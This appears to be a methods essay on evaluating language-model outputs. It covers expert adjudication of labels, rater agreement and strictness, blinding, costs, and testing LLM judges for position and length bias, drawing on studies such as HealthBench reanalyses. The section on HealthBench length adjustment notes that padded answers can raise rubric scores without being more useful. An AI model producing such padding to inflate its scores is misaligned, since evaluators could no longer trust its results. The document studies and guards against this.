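Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each labelling one response as "met" or "not met" on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs. Because they labelled 77% of responses as meeting the criterion, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.38.

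The reanalysis then splits the variance in labels across the whole dataset by source. The physician accounts for 2.4%, the rubric item for 15.8%, and 81.8% remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat that remainder as noise in individual cases, but it also includes real differences between responses, because some meet a criterion and others don't, and the model has no separate term for this. The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of the size of these differences. About 60% of the variance comes from physicians labelling the same case differently, and the other 40% from differences between cases on which they agree. The rubric item explains 16 of those 40 points, so roughly 24 points of the "unexplained" 82 are differences that the physicians recognised consistently.

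The 2.4% matters most for a pass rate because it means few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Individual disagreements therefore mostly cancel out in the average. Replacing one large group of these physicians with another would change many labels but should barely affect the pass rate.

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4.1 both agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but they produce different scores when used as graders on HealthBench. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma against the benchmark's physician labels, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.698. Individual physicians, compared with their colleagues, reached 0.672. Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as grader. Gemma's score was 11.6 points higher on the hard subset and 6.4 points lower on the subset with the most thoroughly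 validated criteria.

When there are only a few human reviewers, one person's strictness can also change the result a lot. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites an evaluation programme in which two reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart.

### Why raw labels are weaker than adjudicated ones

Averaging labels from several people doesn't cancel their errors when they make the same mistake. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot responses to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked factual errors, and GPT-5 searched the same responses for errors. New reviewers then examined 834 passages, nearly all chosen because the earlier labels conflicted. In about 70% of comparisons between a first-round annotator and a medical expert, the annotator had accepted a passage in which the expert then found an error. In fewer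 than 3%, the annotator had marked an error and the expert found none. The annotators mostly erred on the lenient side, so adding more of them would not have corrected the average.

GPT-5 came closer to the experts' judgments, but in 21% of the passages it missed errors that they confirmed. The passages came from disputed cases, so none of these figures is an error rate for ordinary responses. The reviewers may also have found more errors because so many of the passages they saw contained one. Still, the results suggest that the raw labels on long responses are too lenient, and that a judge can help by finding possible errors for experts to check.

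Non-expert labels are weaker evidence still. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared GPT-4.1, given a simple rubric prompt, with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 answers about specialised laboratory work. The study measured error as the average distance from expert scores, as a percentage of the scale. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' 16%, a statistically significant difference. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower, which could be chance. The study estimates that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

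This is good evidence for replacing untrained graders with a model judge, but not for replacing experts. The study treated the experts' scores as correct, so it could not have shown that GPT-4.1 was better than the experts. Dev and colleagues call their human comparison a small pilot and urge benchmark developers to validate judges against domain experts.

HealthBench's disagreements are also between raw labels. Exactly two physicians labeled 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements are one vote against one, with no discussion to resolve them. Many may have come from missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with those problems, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was an open medical question and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Adjudicators can deal with missing context by recording an assumption, such as that the patient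 is an adult, and applying it to every response. This would remove some of the conflicts but far from all, because the effect of missing context and ambiguous wording explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Hisada and colleagues also resolved the two physicians' disagreements before using the labels to validate an automated grader. The reliability of such labels depends on how the disagreements are resolved. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two older datasets of news summaries with human labels for factual consistency. When two model judges agreed with each other but not with the original label, adjudicators sided with the judges in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, though probably fewer than these counts imply, because the procedure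 favoured the judges. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, they saw the judges' explanations before deciding, and any deadlock went to a vote that included the judges' own labels.

### When there is no single right label

Careful adjudicators can still disagree. Cecil and Freedman gave some passages to two reviewers of the same kind. Pairs of medical experts disagreed on 19% of them and pairs of fact-checkers on 33%, so a single reviewer's decision should not count as final.

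Some of these disagreements would disappear if the reviewers compared evidence, but others reflect differences in values. One doctor may want every patient with a certain symptom to go to hospital, while another thinks this would send too many people there unnecessarily. Whoever writes the rubric can choose one of these policies, but the label then records that choice, not a medical fact.

Such cases are best reported separately. Suppose adjudicators label 1,000 responses and find 700 clear passes, 200 clear fails and 100 that pass under one defensible reading of the rubric but fail under another. The pass rate is then 70% to 80%, depending on the reading. If a rival system scores 76% with no contested cases, the data are not enough to tell which system is better. A judge's single figure of 77% for the first system would put it ahead without showing that the ranking depends on how the rubric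 is read.

### Choosing how to label

The right method depends on the stakes, the expertise needed for labelling, the size of the claimed difference and how rare the behaviour is. When these factors point to different rows of the table, evaluators should follow the most demanding row.

| Method | Stakes | Expertise needed | Claimed difference | How common the behaviour is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Any, if the check covers the whole claim | Only to write the check | Any, with enough tasks | Any, with enough tasks |
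| Judge alone | Low, and easy to reverse | A careful layperson could apply the rubric | Large, about 20 points or more | Passes and fails are both common |
| Judge plus human sample | A published result or an ordinary release | Experts can label a few hundred responses | A few points | Common enough to appear in the sample |
| Full adjudication | Serious harm if the label is wrong | Experts often disagree, or the standard is new | Large enough for a small set to detect | Rare: adjudicate every flagged response and a sample of the rest |

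A developer of the medication benchmark from the first section might use all four methods. A script can confirm that a response gives the dose in the required format. A judge alone is enough to discard a prompt that cuts the pass rate from 80% to 50%, since a mistake would do little harm and a reasonable judge's errors are unlikely to produce so large a gap. If the developer wants to publish that its new model scores 84% and the old one 81%, it needs human labels on a sample from each model, because a judge slightly more lenient towards one of them could create that gap. To claim that the model almost never recommends a dangerous combination, the developer needs pharmacists to review every response that the judge flags and some that it doesn't.

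Full adjudication is limited by sample size. With 200 adjudicated responses from each of two systems and pass rates near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 4,000 responses per system, although using the same tasks for both usually reduces that number. Few projects can pay experts for so many labels. When the difference is small, it is therefore better to have a model judge label all the responses and people label a sample, even when experts would be more accurate on each one.

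When the evaluator expects few responses to pass, having experts review only the judge's passes takes little work and catches false passes. In the GPT-5 test on hard olympiad problems, experts would have had to read only seven of the 48 proofs to bring the reported pass rate down from 15% to zero. Experts still need to review a sample of the fails, because the judge may have failed good responses.

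### When the system is better than the experts

Expert labels are somewhat weaker evidence if the tested system is better at the task than the experts. This may have happened on HealthBench by April 2025. The Decoder reports that physicians could improve responses from September 2024 models by editing them, but could not improve those from GPT-4.1 and o3 seven months later. The newer models also scored higher than physicians. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because physicians don't normally write chat replies.

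A person may be able to judge a response even if they could not write one as good. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, and a doctor can recognise a dangerous omission in a response that is otherwise better than the doctor's own. The advantage of checking over writing shrinks as responses become longer and their errors subtler.

The best option is to replace judgement with a check that does not depend on the expert's ability. A system can write its proof in a formal language for a proof checker to verify, and evaluators can score a forecast after the event. Where no such check is possible, experts can judge smaller pieces. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers compared individual passages with published evidence, which is easier than assessing a whole response from memory.

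Experts can also use a model to help them grade. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their graders summaries by o4-mini that listed possible gaps in a proof without giving a verdict. The graders said they worked faster and found errors more accurately. The summaries did not significantly change how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts, which suggests that they did not simply sway graders towards the model's opinion. The researchers still withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini chose which proofs to submit for grading.

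Evaluators can measure how many errors the experts miss by planting some, as Ospanov and colleagues did. Because the evaluators know where the planted errors are, they don't need anyone more capable than the system to find them. Suppose experts find 60 of 100 planted errors and, in the real test, pass 95% of responses. If they miss real errors equally often and raise no false alarms, about 8% of responses contain errors (5% ÷ 0.6), and the true pass rate is about 92%. A system that is better than the experts probably makes errors that are harder to find than planted ones, so even 92% may be too high.

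## How to run human adjudication

Clinical trials have long used committees of doctors to decide, for example, whether a reported heart attack meets the trial's definition of one. The doctors don't know which treatment the patient received. Researchers who test software for diagnosing eye disease adjudicate retinal photographs in a similar way. Researchers in both fields have compared adjudication methods, and much of what they found also applies to language model responses.

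### Write the guideline and pilot it

The guideline is the rubric plus rulings on cases that competent people would otherwise decide differently. In the warfarin task from the first section, criterion (a) requires a warning about a raised risk of bleeding. A guideline could settle the borderline cases like this:

| Wording in the response | Criterion (a) | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "The two don't mix well" | Fail | Names no harm |
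| "You may bruise more easily" | Pass | Names a sign of bleeding that a patient would recognise |
| "It can upset your stomach" | Fail | Names a different harm |
| "Bleeding is possible, but no likelier than usual" | Fail | Denies that the risk is raised |

Another pharmacist might label the second example differently, so the guideline has to specify how to label it before labelling starts. The examples should come from outside the test sample, or labellers will have the answers to part of it.

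A pilot shows where the guideline is still unclear. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* (Cook, Deane and colleagues, 2024) describes one for REVISE, an international trial of a stomach-acid drug in intensive care. Ten committee members judged ten suspected cases of serious bleeding in the upper gut, then met by video to compare their reasoning. They deleted a question from the form and ruled that visible bleeding with none of the other listed signs counts as minor. On ten new cases they agreed 80% of the time. They then relabelled the first ten and agreed on all of them, but this is weak evidence because they had already labelled and discussed those cases. New responses are a better test, so evaluators can keep piloting on new batches of about 20 until a batch raises no question that the guideline leaves open.

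Without a pilot, experts may not notice that they are applying different rules. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease. Some of them looked for signs of swelling in a wider zone of the retina than the protocol allowed. They discovered this only when they discussed their disagreements, and they then had to reassess every image that might show swelling.

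After the pilot, the evaluators freeze the guideline and give it a version number. If labelling exposes a gap in the guideline, they should add a dated ruling and recheck every response the ruling could affect, as Krause's specialists did.

The plan for collecting labels should be final by then too. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), a 15-item checklist from 2011, also work well for planning. The items cover how the researchers chose the cases and raters, how many of each there were, what information the raters had, whether they worked independently and how uncertain the agreement figures are. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* advises researchers to settle basic questions of design and analysis before the study starts, because they can't repair a poor design afterwards. Oster, Carney and colleagues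 (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, used the checklist to build sets of breast biopsies for testing pathologists. They suggest adding an item on how the researchers arrived at the reference diagnosis, the equivalent of a benchmark's adjudicated label.

### Sample both of the judge's verdicts

The simplest sample is a random draw from all the responses the judge labelled. Evaluators can also include extra rare or difficult responses, as long as they record the proportions and weight the results accordingly. Oster and colleagues drew biopsies at random within 20 groups, defined by diagnosis, age and breast density. They took extra cases of two diagnoses that pathologists often get wrong, and planned to adjust for this in the analysis.

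A common mistake is to review only one of the judge's verdicts. A developer who suspects that the judge is too harsh may ask experts to look only at the failed responses. Consider again the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Of 1,000 responses, 600 are good, and the judge passes 570 of those and 80 of the bad ones. If the experts make no mistakes, the pass rate depends on what they review:

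| Experts review | Responses to read | Labels changed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none | 65% |
| Only the judge's fails | 350 | 30 fails become passes | 68% |
| Only the judge's passes | 650 | 80 passes become fails | 57% |
| Both | 1,000 | all 110 errors | 60% |

Reviewing only the fails corrects 30 labels but moves the pass rate further from the true 60%, because the 30 wrong fails had been offsetting some of the 80 wrong passes. Every changed label is now correct, so the developer has no reason to suspect that the pass rate has become less accurate.

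*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) analyses the same shortcut in medicine. A doctor at the hospital decides whether an event occurred, and a central expert reviews only the suspected events. The expert can remove false alarms but never sees the events the doctor missed. Suppose the doctor misses 20% of real events and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, while the expert makes each kind of error 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two-stage process misses 24% of events (20% + 5% − 1%) and raises false alarms in 0.5% of the other cases. Its Youden's J is about 0.76, compared with 0.90 if the expert reviewed everything. The shortcut does as well as full review only when the doctor misses almost nothing. Kahan and colleagues also point out that the shortcut is inconsistent, because it relies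 on the doctor to rule events out but not to identify them.

One-sided review, in which a committee only checks reported events, can affect a trial's conclusion. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* explains that such committees may reject real events for lack of documents. In one such trial, PARAGON-HF, the result was borderline by the committee's labels but nominally positive by the hospital doctors' labels. It was also nominally positive when experts readjudicated the cases with less stringent criteria.

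Evaluators can avoid the problem without reading all 1,000 responses by checking a random 100 of the judge's passes and a random 100 of its fails. They would find about 12 wrong passes and 9 wrong fails. Since the judge passed 65% of the responses and failed 35%, the estimated pass rate is 88% of 65% plus 9% of 35%, or about 60%. A later section covers the margin of error and the sample size.

### Hide the system's name and the judge's verdict

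Labellers should see the task, the response and any reference material that the guideline allows. If the test compares several systems, their responses should go into a single queue, in random order and without the systems' names. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* cites research in which assessors who knew the treatment often exaggerated its effect, but the bias is not always large. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local doctors' estimates of disease progression differed slightly from those of central reviewers, and found no sign of a difference for tumour response. Removing names takes so little work that it is worth doing even if the bias is small.

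Adjudicators can sometimes tell from a response which system wrote it. Surgeons on the committee for *Fixation using alternative implants for the treatment of hip fractures (FAITH)* could tell from an X-ray which implant a patient had, so the trial hid only the name and location of the hospital. Evaluators can likewise delete a sentence in which a model names its developer, even if the model's style remains recognisable.

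Hiding the judge's verdict from experts matters even more than hiding the system's name, because seeing the verdict can pull their labels toward it, even if asking them to correct it looks faster. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In the main comparison, some worked unaided and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of the unaided workers, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen text suggestions.

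Agreement between people also became less informative. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, the share of those tags that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to 38%, and a reader would normally take such agreement as a sign of reliable labels. The suggestions didn't save time: unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, while workers who saw suggestions, and also had to rate them, took 66 to 79 seconds. The task was subjective and the workers were not experts, so pharmacists applying a precise rubric would probably be harder to sway, but the size of the effect is a good reason not to assume so. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that errors compound when evaluators calibrate a judge with labels that a model has influenced.

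Model output can help after the expert has committed to a label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people reveal personal attributes in text, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own first judgement. In several cases the model had found something that people had overlooked in earlier routine work. Evaluators who do this should store the first label separately and use it to calculate human agreement. They should also show labels from a model other than the judge under test, so that the judge doesn't influence the labels used to measure its errors.

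Independent human labels can show that a judge is poor. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated a random subsample using the same rubrics as the judge, without having seen its scores. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.30 on average across three creative tasks.

#### Conflicts of interest and labellers who use AI

Nobody who built the tested system, wrote the judge's prompt or gains from a high score should adjudicate. In *The effect of SENATOR*, a trial protocol on drug side effects in older patients, committee members don't review cases from their own hospital. The committee in *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications* makes its decisions independently of the team that runs the trial. If a small company's only pharmacists helped build the product, it can hire one from outside as the third adjudicator, since that person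 decides the contested cases.

Hiding the judge's verdict is of little use if the labeller asks a similar model for its opinion. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. More had probably received such answers without noticing, because the most experienced researchers reported them more often. AI use is even harder to detect in pass/fail labels, which have no writing style.

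Technical barriers help only a little. Velutharambath and colleagues note that blocking copy and paste makes cheating more work but doesn't prevent it. Barriers also can't make up for a lack of expertise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) blocked copying and screened for bots among 165 crowdworkers, but the workers still agreed with human coders less than language models did. It is safer to recruit a few experts by name, tell them that they may not consult a model, and require a short reason that points to a passage in the response. A labeller can fake the reason, but a third adjudicator will often notice one that doesn't fit.

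### Collect two independent labels

Two experts now label every response without seeing each other's work. Suppose they label 200 responses, with these results:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: pass** | 110 | 25 | 135 |
| **Rater A: fail** | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| **Total** | 125 | 75 | 200 |

The raters agree on 160 responses, or 80%. Rater A passes 67.5% of the responses and rater B 62.5%, so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.675 × 0.625 + 0.325 × 0.375 ≈ 0.544. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.544)/(1 − 0.544) ≈ 0.56.

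The pass rate is still uncertain. Both raters passed 110 responses and they disagreed on 40, so the rate is 55% if all 40 should fail and 75% if all 40 should pass. Averaging the two raters gives 65%, but this assumes that half of the 40 should pass, which nobody has checked. With a single rater, the evaluators would have had one precise-looking figure and no sign that 40 labels were in doubt.

Using more than three raters seldom adds much, and using three helps only if they make different mistakes. In simulations by Kahan and colleagues where assessors were wrong 20% of the time, going from one assessor to three raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40% to 56% when the correlation between assessors was low (0.10), but left it at about 40% when the correlation was high (0.90).

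Fatigue can make both raters less accurate, and *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists it among the main problems of human evaluation. It recommends short sessions, random order and checks for drift during labelling. Giving each rater a different order also helps, because the two usually won't both be tired when they read the same response. Evaluators can also repeat about ten responses, unannounced, near the end. If a rater changes four of those ten labels, the rater needs a break and the guideline may need revision.

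### Settle the splits

The 40 split responses can be settled by vote, by a third person or through discussion. The times below assume 6 minutes to label a response and 10 minutes to settle a split when the decision involves reading or discussing reasons:

| Method | How it works | Expert time for 40 splits | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A third expert labels the response without seeing the other labels | 4 hours | Nobody can sway the others | Produces no reasoned ruling |
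| Third-person decision | A senior expert reads both reasons and decides | 7 hours | One consistent standard | One person's opinion settles every close case |
| Discussion to consensus | Both raters and a third expert talk until they agree | 20 hours | Finds oversights and improves the guideline | A confident member can dominate |

For pass/fail labels, a blind third vote on only the items where two experts disagree gives the same result as having three experts vote on every item. With 200 items and 40 disagreements, this takes 440 labels instead of 600.

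The best evidence for having graders discuss their disagreements comes from Krause and colleagues. Three specialists first graded each photograph alone, then discussed every image on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and a majority vote would have found 88%. The specialists rarely reported disease that wasn't there, so most of their errors were missed cases. Discussion can correct these even when two of the three specialists missed the same case.

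This comparison somewhat favours discussion because it treats the consensus as the correct grade. If a persuasive specialist talked the other two into a wrong grade, the study would count the original majority as mistaken. Kahan and colleagues recommend group decisions only where they are likely to reduce errors. A dominant member makes the group act more like one person, which cancels the benefit of having several.

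*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared grading by a single reader, by majority vote, and by two readers with a third who settles disagreements. Experienced readers graded photographs of 129 eyes by each method, and other readers then repeated the process. All three methods were reproducible, with a weighted kappa above 0.8. Majority voting had the highest kappa, but it left 11% of the images without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two. Domalpally and colleagues therefore prefer having a third reader settle disagreements. Their study measured whether each method gives the same grade when repeated, which doesn't show that the grade is correct.

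For most benchmarks, a sensible compromise is to have a third expert settle disagreements and keep a panel for cases that expose a gap in the guideline. The third expert first labels the response blind, then reads both raters' reasons and writes a ruling. Reading the reasons catches many of the oversights that a discussion would find, at about a third of the cost. Gaps in the guideline go to a panel of all three because the ruling will affect other responses. The committee in *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* used a similar sequence for most heart-related events: two reviewers, then a third, then a panel meeting. Cook and colleagues let the two original reviewers talk first and bring in a blinded third only if they still disagree. This settles simple slips quickly, but the more senior reviewer may win arguments because of seniority.

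### Record reasons and allow "cannot be decided"

Each rater should write a sentence on why the response passes or fails, and the third expert should do the same for the final ruling. Evaluators must keep the original labels, because they can't calculate agreement from the final ones. It also helps to ask raters how sure they are. The form that Oster and colleagues gave their pathologists had a box for borderline cases, six-point scales for difficulty and confidence, and a question about whether they would have wanted a second opinion.

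Sorting the reasons for disagreement into types makes them more useful. Krause and colleagues had a specialist classify 193 disagreements between the consensus and the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. In 36% the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and in 20% the cause was an artefact such as dust on the lens. Training can reduce the number of missed microaneurysms, but errors caused by artefacts need to be addressed with examples in the guideline. Sorting a benchmark's logged disagreements might similarly show that half of them concern a single criterion.

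Some responses have no correct label under the guideline. The question may leave out a fact the answer depends on, or the rubric may not cover the case. Forcing labellers to choose makes these labels arbitrary, so the form needs a third option, "cannot be decided", with a required reason. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a retinal study in Liberia, graders decided whether an image was good enough to grade before looking for disease. Labellers can likewise check that the task contains enough information before judging the response.

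Undecided responses should stay in the count. Suppose the third expert passes 22 of the 40 splits, fails 12 and cannot decide on 6. The pass rate is then between 66% (132 of 200) and 69% (138 of 200). Dropping the six would give a single figure, 68%, but would hide the uncertainty they cause. It would also make the test easier for a judge by removing the hardest cases. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* discarded every eye to which three specialists had given three different grades, so its tool was never tested on the eyes they disagreed about most.

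### Recheck some of the agreed labels

Two experts can agree and both be wrong. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that raters can be highly reliable because they share a bias. The risk is greater if one of the two raters is a model. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the reference grade for some images was the one the software and the local grader agreed on, so if both missed the disease, the study counted both as correct.

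Evaluators can measure this by sending some agreed responses to the third expert as well. Mixing them with the splits keeps the third expert from knowing which cases were contested. In the 200-response example, a fifth of the agreed labels would be 22 passes and 10 fails. Suppose the third expert fails 2 of the 22 passes and agrees with all 10 fails. If a panel confirms both changes, about 10 of the 110 agreed passes are probably wrong, and the pass rate falls from 66–69% to about 61–64%.

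That estimate is rough, because 2 errors in a sample of 22 could mean anything from 2 to about 30 errors among the 110. The recheck is therefore best used to decide whether more labels need review. If it overturns nothing, the evaluators can accept the other agreed labels with some confidence. If it overturns two or more labels of one kind, they should have the third expert read all the agreed labels of that kind.

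### Correct for strict and lenient raters

Some experts are stricter than others. In the example, rater A passed ten more responses than rater B. They disagreed on 40 responses, of which A passed 25 and B passed 15. If the two were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 15% of the time, so the difference could be chance. A difference in strictness would do little harm here anyway, because both raters labelled every response.

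Differences in strictness matter more when many raters each label only some of the responses. Suppose two systems are equally good, but a lenient rater passes 70% of responses and a strict one 60%. If the lenient rater labels 80% of the first system's responses and the strict rater 80% of the second's, the first system scores 68% and the second 62%. Assigning responses to raters at random removes most of this gap. If that isn't possible, a statistical model can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it.

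Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use item response theory, which test designers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their version, the many-facet Rasch model, adds the severity of the rater. For a pass/fail label it reduces to:

log(chance of pass / chance of fail) = quality of response − difficulty of criterion − severity of rater

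For example, if quality minus difficulty is 1, a rater of average severity (0) passes the response 73% of the time, a strict rater (1) passes it 50% of the time, and a lenient rater (−1) passes it 88% of the time. Fitting the model estimates the quality, difficulty and severity values that best explain the observed labels. For longer scales, it also estimates where each rater places the boundary between neighbouring scores, which identifies raters who avoid the extreme scores.

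Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources on a scale of 1 to 7. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of those two had happened to get raters who were unusually strict and tended to use the middle of the scale.

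The new ranking is less certain than the finding that some raters are strict. Many summaries had only one rater, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They also fitted the model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a version that included the system as a factor. The corrected scores of different systems may therefore be on slightly different scales.

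The model can separate strict raters from bad responses only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one group labels only the first half of the responses and another only the second, a lower pass rate in one half could come from either. A simple way to create overlap is to have every rater label the same 20 or 30 responses, though Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per response. The correction only compares raters with each other, so if all of them are too lenient, the corrected pass rate will also be too high, and only the recheck or planted errors can reveal it.

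### What it costs in expert hours

At 6 minutes a label, adjudicating the 200 responses takes about 68 hours:

| Step | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 3 experts × 40 responses × 6 minutes, plus two one-hour meetings | 18 |
| Two independent labels | 400 labels × 6 minutes | 40 |
| Third-person decisions | 40 splits × 10 minutes | 7 |
| Recheck | 32 agreed responses × 6 minutes | 3 |

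Each final label takes about 20 minutes of expert time, so 200 labels cost roughly $10,000 at $150 an hour. The length of the responses affects the total most. If each response is a legal opinion that takes half an hour to read, the two independent labels alone take 200 hours.

Some medical evidence suggests that this effort can be unnecessary. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* re-examined a stroke trial with 4,881 patients and found that central adjudication barely changed the estimated effect of the treatment. The hospital doctors were well trained and didn't know who had received the drug. But the trial compared two groups, and errors that are equally common in both don't change which group does better. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two systems is better may therefore need only one trained, blinded expert per response, but an evaluator who publishes a pass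 rate needs more than that.

If the budget is too small, reducing the number of responses is better than reducing the number of raters. Halving the sample to 100 responses saves about 25 hours and widens the margin of error from about ±7 to ±9 percentage points. Dropping the second rater saves about 27 hours, but the evaluators would no longer know which 40 responses the experts disagree about.

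## How to test a judge before using it

Evaluators need adjudicated labels to measure how often a judge wrongly passes or fails a response, but they can find several of its faults without them. If a judge's verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of two answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. These tests require only judge calls, so evaluators can run them first and save expert hours for judges that pass.

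A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send every original prompt twice. If 9% of verdicts change after an edit and 4% change on a plain repeat, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as bias.

### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two answers may favour one position. To test this, evaluators show each pair in both orders and count the flips, which are pairs where the judge picks the same position both times. If one answer in each pair is better, every flip contains one wrong verdict, so a flip rate of 20% means that at least 10% of verdicts are wrong.

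Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs after the summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. Zarei and colleagues think that judges choose by position when they can't see a difference in quality. That fits their data, since nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, but they did not test it directly. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "equal" and had to assess each criterion before choosing.

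The direction of a judge's position bias is hard to predict from the model alone. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 329 of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons showed an order effect, and in 273 of those it chose whichever answer came second in both orderings.

Newer judges do much better on some tests. Lukassen and colleagues found that five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers in each of 439 pairs swapped places. Each pair had a preferred and a rejected answer, so many were probably easier to tell apart than the summaries. To compare two similar systems, an evaluator should run the swap on those systems' responses and not rely on a published flip rate.

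A judge can also be consistent and wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where they didn't flip. On the pairs where they did flip, they matched it 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

How the code reads the verdict also affects the result. Some evaluation software skips the judge's written answer and takes the verdict with the highest probability of being the judge's first word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs where the judge would not have begun with a verdict. The shortcut gave a flip rate of 90%, compared with 47% when the judge wrote its answer out. Evaluators should test the judge with the same code they will use for the benchmark.

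A judge that labels one response at a time often has a reference answer as well. Evaluators can't swap two responses to test such a judge, but they can put the reference before the response in one run and after it in another. The method tested in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) scores each response in both orders and averages the two scores.

### Length and padding

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When every summary had to be about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the drop may reflect real differences in content, because longer summaries could include more facts without that requirement.

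An evaluator can test whether padding affects a judge by adding text with no content, such as a sentence restating the question, and running the judge again. The correct label stays the same, so any change beyond the judge's normal variation between runs is an error. Some judges penalize padding, which can lead them to choose the wrong answer only when the better one is padded, so Lukassen and colleagues pad the better answer in one test and the worse answer in another. For pass/fail labels, evaluators can pad both passing and failing responses and count the changes in each direction. If padding changes 14 of 200 responses from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail, it raises the pass rate by 5 percentage points.

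### Why OpenAI adjusts HealthBench for length

OpenAI now reports length-adjusted HealthBench scores in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to describe their safety tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy the rubric's positive criteria, and that developers could exploit this to raise scores without making answers more useful. This can happen even with a perfect judge, because a response that lists twenty possible warnings will probably include the three that the rubric rewards.

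OpenAI estimated the effect by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. A HealthBench answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, and a shorter one gains at the same rate. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters, so it lost about 13 points. The adjustment reverses much of the ranking, as four of the models in this card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate:

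| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
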